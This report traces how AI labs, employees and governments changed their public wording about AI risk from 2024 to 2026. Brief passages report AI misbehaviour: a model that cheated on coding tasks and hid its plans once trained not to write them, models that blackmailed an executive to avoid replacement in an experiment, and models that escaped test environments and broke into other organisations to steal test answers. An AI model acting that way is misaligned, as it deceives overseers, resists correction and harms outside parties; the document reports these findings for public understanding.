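Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of the largest models but did not cover smaller ones, which might prove just as dangerous. In the sponsors' *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too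 far and for not going far enough. The veto suggests that people's positions on a particular law may not show what they believe about AI risk.

### The argument over speaking plainly

Contracts only partly explain why lab employees were cautious. One former OpenAI researcher recalled being scared to speak publicly even when they hardly cared whether they kept their job. Looking back, the researcher often couldn't identify anything concrete they had had to fear.

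AI safety researchers disagree about whether to resist this caution. Connor Leahy, a campaigner on AI risk, and Nate Soares of MIRI say many colleagues soften their views to seem reasonable. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau address people who joined AI companies to make the technology safer and privately think the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in human disempowerment or extinction. They want these people to say so publicly and to support a ban on artificial general intelligence.

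Soares argues that staying quiet misleads politicians. Lab leaders often say that AI is risky, but they rarely add that they would prefer everyone, including their own company, to stop. Listeners notice the omission and conclude that the danger can't be that serious. Soares says he has heard this reaction from several elected officials. He thinks that if even twelve respected people at one lab spoke out, others would find it easier to follow, and a cascade would begin.

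Debating Soares, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued that a few more names would hardly matter when Hinton was already giving the same warning. The researcher would have been shocked if more than 50 lab employees had called for a shutdown. The researcher also argued that speaking out could lead senior managers to see safety staff as troublemakers, which would make the managers harder to persuade when a decision mattered, and that an internal memo might achieve more.

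The DeepMind researcher also described how companies shape what their employees say without telling anyone to lie. Staff generally need permission to give interviews, and those who cause trouble stop getting it. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast before release. The researcher tried to say only true things in interviews and avoid subjects where that was hard, but admitted that listeners might draw the wrong conclusions. The researcher advised assuming that anyone who represents a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind.

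That is sensible advice, but listeners may not follow it well enough. In Braghieri's experiment with students, people didn't fully allow for the pressure on speakers, and politicians who know little about AI labs may do no better, which favours Soares's side. But the DeepMind researcher's fear of losing influence isn't irrational. The same fear silences the honest engineers in Morris's model.

They also disagree about how many people are hiding their views. The DeepMind researcher thought a ban was politically unrealistic and that it might be possible to make AI safe without one. Someone who believes this can decline to call for a ban without hiding anything. Other lab employees in the discussion held very different opinions. One at OpenAI thought AI was very unlikely to kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades. One at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless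 and thought that pausing progress for decades would be an improvement, but was only about 70% confident of that, so measured language could describe this view accurately.

The Anthropic employee also reported saying such things regularly inside the company with few social repercussions, but doubted this would be true at other labs. Comparing what the same people write on internal message boards with what they write in public would show how much they soften their views, but only the companies have the internal records.

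### Whistleblower law since 2024

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate the most advanced models, according to the California State Senate. Like the Right to Warn signers, the experts pointed out that a company's actions can be clearly dangerous without breaking any law. They suggested that whistleblower protections might cover employees who report such risks in good faith.

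Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did some of this. According to Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), written by supporters days before Newsom's decision, the bill legally protects employees who report evidence of catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53 to government authorities. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, that Newsom had signed it.

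In Washington, the main supporter of similar protections has been Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa. In August 2024 Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about OpenAI whistleblowers' complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, and Grassley feared the agreements were stopping staff from reporting problems to regulators.

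The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would make it illegal for employers to punish people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Senator Chuck Grassley and senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, even though the Trump administration was then hostile to talk of AI safety. Grassley's office says that 22 groups have backed it. But as of June 2026 it was still in committee, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

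Both measures focus on reports to the authorities, while the Right to Warn signers also wanted protection for employees who go to the public. A lab employee in California now has some legal protection when telling the state about a catastrophic risk, but still depends much more on the employer's tolerance when saying the same thing in an interview.

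## 2025: companies and government institutes change their wording

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 changed the political climate around AI more abruptly than anything had since the extinction statement. By June, British and American officials had removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and the frontier labs were using the president's own phrases when they wrote to the White House. Over the same months, the labs' tests suggested that their models were becoming more dangerous.

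A company can change the policy it recommends without changing how it describes the danger, and vice versa. An engineer who thinks AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon might want the government to license AI models one year and oppose licences the next, perhaps because she has come to fear that a foreign rival will catch up. OpenAI's stated policy preferences changed a lot between 2023 and 2025, but the risks it reported in its technical documents did not shrink, and some grew.

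### What the new administration rewarded

Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed a new order, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that obstructed this policy. The new order does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order.

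In Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He also said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). In Morris's model, honest advisers stay silent because they fear this kind of suspicion. A frontier lab that warned about its own models that spring knew Vance might see the warning as an attempt to shut out competitors.

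Vance did acknowledge some dangers. He promised to stop authoritarian governments from stealing American AI, compared the technology to a sabre that is "dangerous in the wrong hands", and said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window". Companies could therefore still talk about spies and weapons with little political risk, but asking for general safety rules had become riskier.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

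Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle promised that its work "won't change", but the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek points out that when the institute opened in November 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", starting with social harms.

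In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Neither that list nor the original announcement mentioned people losing control of AI. But the government had not dismissed this risk. On the day Kyle sent the letter, a minister told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

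A change in who was speaking can't explain the new British wording, because the same party, minister and institute chair were in place before and after it. The timing suggests that American politics played a part. But the announcement also included a new crime team and an agreement with Anthropic, which officials could hardly have arranged in the three days after Vance spoke, so they had probably decided on the change before his speech, perhaps with Trump's election in mind.

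Axios reported that staff at the US AI Safety Institute were not invited to the Paris AI summit and that the administration then targeted them for dismissal. The decision to target them may have had little to do with AI, because the administration was firing recently hired employees across the government and most of the institute's staff were recent hires.

In March, NIST, the institute's parent agency, changed its agreement with the outside scientists who worked with the institute. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a Wired report. It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content. It asked the scientists instead to reduce "ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Trump's January order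 contains the phrases "ideological bias", "human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness", so the president's wording appeared in instructions to individual scientists within two months.

On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. Yet under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the institute kept much of its old work, including tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In both the British and the American announcements, "safety" occurs only in the institute's old name, while "security" and "risks" occur repeatedly.

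Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, MacKenzie (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*) was pleased that the institute had kept its "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), a Harvard researcher, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie was right about the weapons tests, but the word "demonstrable" supports Carvao's view. Nobody can yet demonstrate that people will lose control of a future system, so a centre that studies only demonstrable risks has a reason to leave out the danger experts argue about most.

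Someone who tracked only the names of government bodies would also have missed the administration's move back towards oversight. In May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium to reflect goals that included "innovation and adoption", The National (2026) reported. That same spring, the White House was discussing whether to review new models before release.

### What three labs asked the White House for

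In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received 8,755, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all submitted comments between 6 and 13 March. They addressed the same officials in the same political climate, so differences between their comments must come from something else, such as the companies' beliefs or interests.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all borrowed the administration's language. OpenAI opened with a quotation from Trump's January order. Google quoted the same order and repeated Vance's hope that America would "catch lightning in a bottle". Anthropic wrote of strengthening "America's dominance and leadership". This is a simple audience effect, and it reveals almost nothing about what the companies believed, since a company can easily quote the administration whatever its own views. Their requests are more informative.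 Meyer (2025) wrote in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that they "don't all want the same things".

In OpenAI's submission, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis to keep it informed about AI's risks and capabilities, in return for protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave the example of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman had previously "begged for AI regulation many times."

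In the submission, Lehane mentioned that frontier models can worsen cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but only as part of a request for the government to share tools and classified intelligence with companies. He presented China as the main danger. He argued that DeepSeek's R1 model showed that America's lead was narrowing, and that hundreds of proposed state laws could slow American companies further.

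OpenAI had begun to resist binding rules before Trump's election, so the change of president can't explain why it opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, in August 2024. It argued then that the dangers were a federal matter. Seven months later, after Trump took office, OpenAI asked for the federal scheme to be voluntary, and the new political climate may explain why it asked for so little.

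Google's policy preferences changed less. In 2023 it told the Commerce Department that existing regulators, with guidance from NIST, should oversee AI, and it argued against creating a new AI agency. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google again favoured existing regulators and also called for Congress to override state laws on frontier models.

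Google's tone about risk is more striking. In its submission, Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" for too long, and was pleased that this was "beginning to shift". Less than two years earlier, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement, but he and Google's policy staff may never have agreed. Google also asked for standards to address the national security risks of frontier systems, so it still acknowledged some danger.

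Anthropic (2025) warned the White House that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It added that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's malicious purpose was obvious. The company also asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, two weeks after Axios reported planned firings there.

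Anthropic had nevertheless softened one request. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release. By March 2025, the company wanted the government to require tests only if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and said officials first needed the means to gather that evidence. Yet its account of the danger had become firmer, because it could now cite measurements, whereas in 2023 Amodei had offered a prediction that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two to three years.

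Anthropic also presented almost every risk as a threat to national security, the kind of danger Vance had been willing to discuss. It praised the chip restrictions that began in Trump's first term and asked for tighter ones. Tighter restrictions would slow Chinese competitors as well as foreign armies, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to want them.

OpenAI and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also includes Anthropic. In its own comments that week, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) described its work as managing "the most significant national security and public safety risks" from frontier AI. The two companies were prepared to acknowledge more danger through the Forum than their individual letters suggested.

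Companies also influenced the government. Lehane had suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as a single "front door" for AI companies, and told an interviewer that it could be their main point of contact with the federal government (Insurance Journal, 2025). When Lutnick renamed the institute in June, its new duties included serving as "industry's primary point of contact". The administration may have had this idea independently, but we shouldn't assume that companies only followed the political climate.

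### Sam Altman before the Senate, 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman testified to senators on 16 May 2023 and again on 8 May 2025, so his statements can be compared before and after the change of government. For 2023, the comparison below uses an unofficial transcript at HygoNews, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury and The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). For 2025, it uses the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), a report by the privacy association IAPP and a summary quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

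| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to release models | An agency could license AI systems | Requiring checks before release would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | Models should have to pass specific tests, such as whether they can copy themselves | On standards from NIST: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." |
| Who decides what is safe | Independent auditors should check models against the standards | Industry can work out the right standards and guardrails |
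| Government's role | Intervention will be critical to reducing the risks | "Sensible regulation that does not slow us down" |

On each subject, Altman moved towards less government involvement. How far he moved on permission depends on what he was rejecting. The summary quoted by thezvi describes proposals for developers to vet their own systems, and thezvi asks whether OpenAI planned to stop doing so. The Future of Life Institute recorded the same remark as a rejection of government approval. Someone could oppose government approval and still test every model carefully, and OpenAI did continue to test its models.

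Altman's stated view of the danger is harder to compare over time. Even in 2023, he did not bring up extinction first. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman then talked about jobs. He said that the technology could "go quite wrong" only after another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not revealed his worst fear. Two weeks later, Altman signed the extinction statement.

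Senators' questions had changed too. At a 2023 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on rules for AI (*Oversight of A.I*, 2023), senators of both parties supported a federal AI agency, according to Pillsbury. In 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation (*Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). Its chairman, Ted Cruz, called standards a "code word for regulation".

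In both 2023 and 2025, Altman's testimony broadly agreed with what many of the senators in front of him already wanted. If the audience shaped his answers, it may have done so both times, and his 2023 call for licences deserves as much scepticism as his later opposition to them, though people often treat the 2023 testimony as his sincere view and the 2025 testimony as the compromise.

But the audience doesn't explain everything. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses in 2025 whether the country needed NIST's standards, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave said yes. Only Altman didn't. All four spoke under the same government, and Smith's company also sells AI. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that all four favoured a hands-off approach overall, so saying yes evidently didn't conflict with the mood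 of the hearing. Altman's answer looks more like OpenAI's own position than a concession to Cruz.

### What the labs' researchers published meanwhile

In 2025, the labs' technical documents moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's and Google's lobbying. The labs write these documents for researchers, customers and safety specialists. They include "system cards", which report the tests a company ran on a new model.

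| Company | Request to the White House, March 2025 | Technical documents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary cooperation and relief from state laws | February: models "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats. July: stricter biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent |
| Google | Less attention to risks and relief from state laws | April: a long paper on preventing AI from severely harming humanity. September: new safety measures for models that might resist shutdown |
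| Anthropic | More government testing and tighter chip controls | May: stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. June: AI models resort to blackmail in an experiment |

OpenAI published its February warning in the system card for its deep research tool, sixteen days before Lehane's submission. OpenAI expected its models to cross its "high" threshold for biological risk soon. Lehane's passage on risk refers to such dangers in general terms and does not include that forecast.

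Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to add safeguards once a model reached a certain level of danger. In May, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about ChatGPT agent in July.

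These decisions are better evidence of what a company believes than a paragraph in a policy letter, because safeguards cost money and can annoy customers by blocking harmless questions. These drawbacks are mild, though, and a company might still benefit, since a model that needs special protection sounds impressive.

The labs also published findings about misbehaviour. On 10 March, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described an AI model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to cheat. When they trained the model not to write such plans, it kept cheating without writing them down. OpenAI sent its optimistic submission to the White House three days later.

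In June, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which researchers gave sixteen models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail when they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The experiment did not establish how often models would do this outside the test.

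Technical and political writing had diverged at OpenAI and Google, but much less at Anthropic, which cited its own test results in its letter to the White House. One explanation is that companies adapt their message to the reader. Another is that researchers write the system cards while policy staff write to the White House, and both groups could be sincere.

Technical documents were not free of outside pressure either. In April, OpenAI revised the framework that sets its safeguards to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* found that by mid-2025 even "safety" had become mostly a technical term on OpenAI's website. These documents are therefore an imperfect substitute for the anonymous surveys that nobody repeated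 that year.

### People who went against the climate

In June 2025 Congress was considering a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Dario Amodei opposed the ban in a *New York Times* op-ed, *Don't Let A.I. Companies Off the Hook*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He began with a test in which Claude attempted blackmail, and proposed a federal law requiring frontier labs to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. This federal standard could later replace state laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

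Amodei was disagreeing with many of the Republicans who controlled Congress and the White House, and with the competitors who had asked for relief from state laws in March. This is evidence against the idea that every lab leader simply followed the political climate. It is weaker evidence against self-interest, because Anthropic already published much of what Amodei wanted to make compulsory. The rule would have required little change from Anthropic while forcing less open competitors to disclose more.

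The political consequences became clearer in October. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, describing AI as a mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine. David Sacks replied by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, applying Vance's earlier warning about incumbents to a specific company.

A week later, Amodei published a statement that emphasised how much Anthropic and the administration had in common. He mentioned a defence contract worth up to $200 million, praised parts of the Action Plan and said he agreed with Vance about maximising AI's benefits while minimising its harms. But he still defended Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and for chip controls. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that Anthropic was trying to crush start-ups.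 Pressure from the White House seems to have changed Amodei's tone much more than the policies he supported.

The next day, 22 October, the Future of Life Institute released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers called for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely, and strong public support for doing so. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Bannon's signature shows that the political climate was not uniform, even on the American right.

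The heads of the frontier labs did not sign the 2025 statement, which demanded a ban on what their companies were trying to build. They had signed the extinction statement, but it proposed no rules, so the difference does not show that they had stopped worrying. The pause letter of March 2023 is a better comparison, and they had not signed that either. Hinton and Bengio, who had no frontier lab to protect, were still giving their earlier warnings, now to a less receptive government.

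### Why the wording changed

Judging by their companies' technical documents, lab leaders probably hadn't changed their minds about how dangerous AI was. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened safeguards in 2025, and Google planned for models that might resist shutdown. But leaders could have sincerely changed their minds about regulation. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 gave anyone who feared that China would overtake the United States a new reason to oppose rules that might slow American companies.

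OpenAI argued that R1 made state laws more harmful, while Anthropic, which learned of R1 at the same time, argued that it made government testing more urgent. The two companies had taken opposite sides on SB 1047 the previous summer, so each could fit the new evidence to a position it already held.

The political climate best explains what the texts have in common, such as the talk of dominance, the move away from the word "safety" and the framing of risks as threats to national security. It also explains the British renaming better than any new fact about AI does. It can't explain why three companies that wrote to the same office within a week asked for such different policies.

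Commercial interest better explains the change in wording, particularly at OpenAI. By March 2025 more than 400 million people were using ChatGPT, and the company faced hundreds of state bills that could affect its main product. At the first hearing in 2023, Altman said that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI (GeekWire, 2023), so it would be too simple to say that he supported regulation only to burden smaller competitors. The clearest sign of self-interest is that OpenAI's support faded when legislators proposed rules that would bind it.

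Some people thought the change of tone was overdue. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called Vance's speech "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety problem. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, described Biden's approach as "fear-based" in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. Companies had released many models more capable than GPT-4 since the pause letter, and no catastrophe had followed.

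Two years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about the largest dangers. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% over a decade, spread evenly, the chance of getting through two years without one is about 98%. On a shorter-term risk, the evidence was starting to support the warnings. In July 2023 Amodei estimated that AI would become a serious help with biological weapons in two to three years, and 22 months later Anthropic could no longer rule out that its own model gave such help.

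The critics have a better case against licensing. In 2023 there were no agreed tests that a government agency could use to grant or refuse a licence, and even Anthropic wrote in 2025 that officials lacked the capacity to gather the necessary evidence. Altman could reasonably have turned against a licensing agency without becoming any less worried about AI. Google's complaint about "disproportionate attention to the risks" is harder to defend, because within three weeks its own AI lab published the paper on how to stop advanced AI from severely harming humanity.

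## July to September 2026: lab employees warn in public

In July 2026, more than 1,100 frontier lab employees signed a statement about AI advancing faster than people can control it, compared with the thirteen people who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024. By September, senior researchers were warning of human extinction under their own names, while President Trump called such fears a hoax. The researchers may have had new evidence, or they may have learned how many colleagues already agreed with them. Some critics thought they wanted publicity before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

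### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. Its signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down together.

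Employees could sign the statement without defying their bosses. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google and Meta. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. This support probably helps explain why fewer than a quarter of the signers withheld their names. The share was much higher among the current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter, which was about retaliation.

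The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they didn't mention extinction. A policy specialist who had talked to many of them told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, suggests that the signers may have kept the wording vague because of the political climate. A signature therefore shows that someone wanted the option of slowing down, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

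The statement came after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had escaped from test environments and compromised at least three organisations, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Newton is the Platformer columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic. In August an outside investigation showed that the OpenAI incident was much worse than the first announcements had implied, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). These three writers campaign for a halt to such research, but people worried about losing control of AI had predicted escapes like these.

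### One week in September

OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Three days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the labs agreed on shared safety standards.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also described preference falsification, or something close to it, when he wrote that executives and senior researchers often soften their words in the press but that he had heard the same people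 express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon within a day and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, also expressed support (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

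Amodei joined in on Saturday with a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. He still planned to keep building AI. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the labs and governments to cooperate on the pace of development and to let in more outside observers.

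### Against the White House, with the public

The federal government opposed a slowdown. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" on the day Coxon resigned, arguing that China wouldn't. The following Monday, Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy".

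Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to avoid angering the White House, which that summer had made Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In his posts Trump boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). Lab employees who warned of extinction that month therefore risked government retaliation against their companies, and the idea that experts say whatever the government rewards can't explain their warnings.

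The public was much more receptive. In early 2026 Americans were split roughly evenly into three groups over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. By March a majority opposed them. Lichtenberg cites polls from around the time of Coxon's resignation in which at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area, a higher share than opposed a nuclear plant. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

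People can oppose data centres without fearing extinction from AI. In one poll, 77% were worried about higher electricity prices, which would be a reason to oppose a data centre even if AI were perfectly safe. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a later poll that asked more directly about AI. Of the 2,140 adults surveyed from 24 to 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

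That poll came two weeks after the warnings, so it can't show what the public thought beforehand, and the warnings may have produced some of the concern. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

Researchers who warned about AI could thus expect hostility from the White House and sympathy from many voters. Some members of Congress were also receptive. A few days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Within about two days of the resignation, Senator Ted Cruz, who had called standards a "code word for regulation" in 2025, described the risk as "scary as hell".

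Lab employees' warnings came soon after the July incidents and the release of Astra, months after public opinion on data centres turned in spring. If the employees had only been waiting for a sympathetic public, we might have expected them to speak in spring. The public mood may still have influenced how bluntly they spoke, but events inside the labs fit the timing of the warnings better.

### Why colleagues joined in this time

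Coxon wasn't the first researcher to leave a frontier lab with a warning. The table uses view counts from Lichtenberg and paddo.

| Date | Who resigned | What they wrote | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in two days |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | The labs are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million in five days |

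Leike's and Coxon's posts were less alike than Lichtenberg suggests by calling them nearly identical. Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone within a few years, a claim more likely to spread. But Sharma's warning, only seven months before Coxon's, was also stark and reached less than a hundredth as many people.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter devised a model that helps explain how similar events can have such different results, and Kuran used the same idea to study people who hide their political views. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before that person will. The extinction statement of 2023 needed somebody willing to sign first. In Granovetter's model the next person matters just as much:

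1. As in the earlier example of a letter, ten researchers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 all end up speaking.

2. Now raise the second researcher's threshold from 1 to 2. The first researcher still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people. Only one of the ten speaks, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

3. In Kuran's version, thresholds depend on how strongly people hold a belief and on what they would lose by voicing it. Suppose all ten researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and the second one's threshold rose because she lowered her estimate to 18%. The group's average estimate falls from 20% to 19.8%, while the number of public warnings falls from ten to one. If her threshold rose because of a promotion that gave her more to lose, nobody's estimate has changed at all.

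4. Finally, keep the higher threshold but have the most reluctant researcher speak in the same week as the first, for reasons of his own. Two people have now spoken, so the two researchers waiting for two speakers join in. That makes four, which brings in those waiting for three and four, and soon all ten have spoken again.

Leike and Sharma may have been like the lone speaker in step 2. September looks more like step 4, because Pachocki and Coxon spoke two days apart, apparently independently. More than a thousand lab employees had signed the July statement, so anyone who worried about losing control of AI knew that others shared the worry. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry might need ways to coordinate. Coxon seems to have signed it too, according to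 Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI.

Under the model, people with more to lose should also wait longer. Amodei, who had a company to protect, published his essay four days after Coxon resigned and after several of Amodei's staff had agreed with Coxon. Pachocki seems to be an exception, since he holds one of the most senior jobs at OpenAI and spoke first. But he may have risked little, because his essay appeared on OpenAI's website, evidently with the company's permission.

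Nobody has measured these people's thresholds, and a model like this is easy to fit to events after they have happened. The order of events also doesn't show why a threshold fell. The same person could have decided to speak because of a frightening test result, a supportive colleague or a favorable opinion poll.

In Granovetter's model, people's words can change while their beliefs stay the same. Kuran and Sunstein describe how beliefs can change too, in what they call an "availability cascade". People find a danger more plausible because they keep hearing about it, then repeat it themselves, so others hear about it more. Someone with no particular opinion about AI might have seen Coxon's post on Tuesday, Hubinger's reply on Wednesday and a worried senator on Thursday. These would have seemed like three separate pieces of evidence, even though Hubinger and the senator were both reacting to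 Coxon.

This probably describes the public and the politicians better than the researchers. Hubinger already knew, without reading a viral post, that AI might be dangerous. Members of Congress knew much less about AI, and Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks many of them took up the issue because it was gaining attention. Open disagreement was still common, however, so not everyone who doubted the danger had fallen silent.

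### What the speakers had learned

If new evidence prompted the warnings, the people who gave them should have become more worried during 2026. We can check this for some of them by comparing their warnings with their earlier statements.

Newton, citing the *Washington Post*, points out that Hubinger had been posting such warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger guessed that an AI system that thought it could kill us would do so. By 2026, the main change was that more people were listening, although his estimate of the risk may also have risen.

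Pachocki's essay supports the evidence explanation much more strongly, because he describes specific changes. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expected that AI progress could continue at its current speed until AI systems were increasingly driving their own development. He also reported that one of the company's most important safety methods was becoming less reliable.

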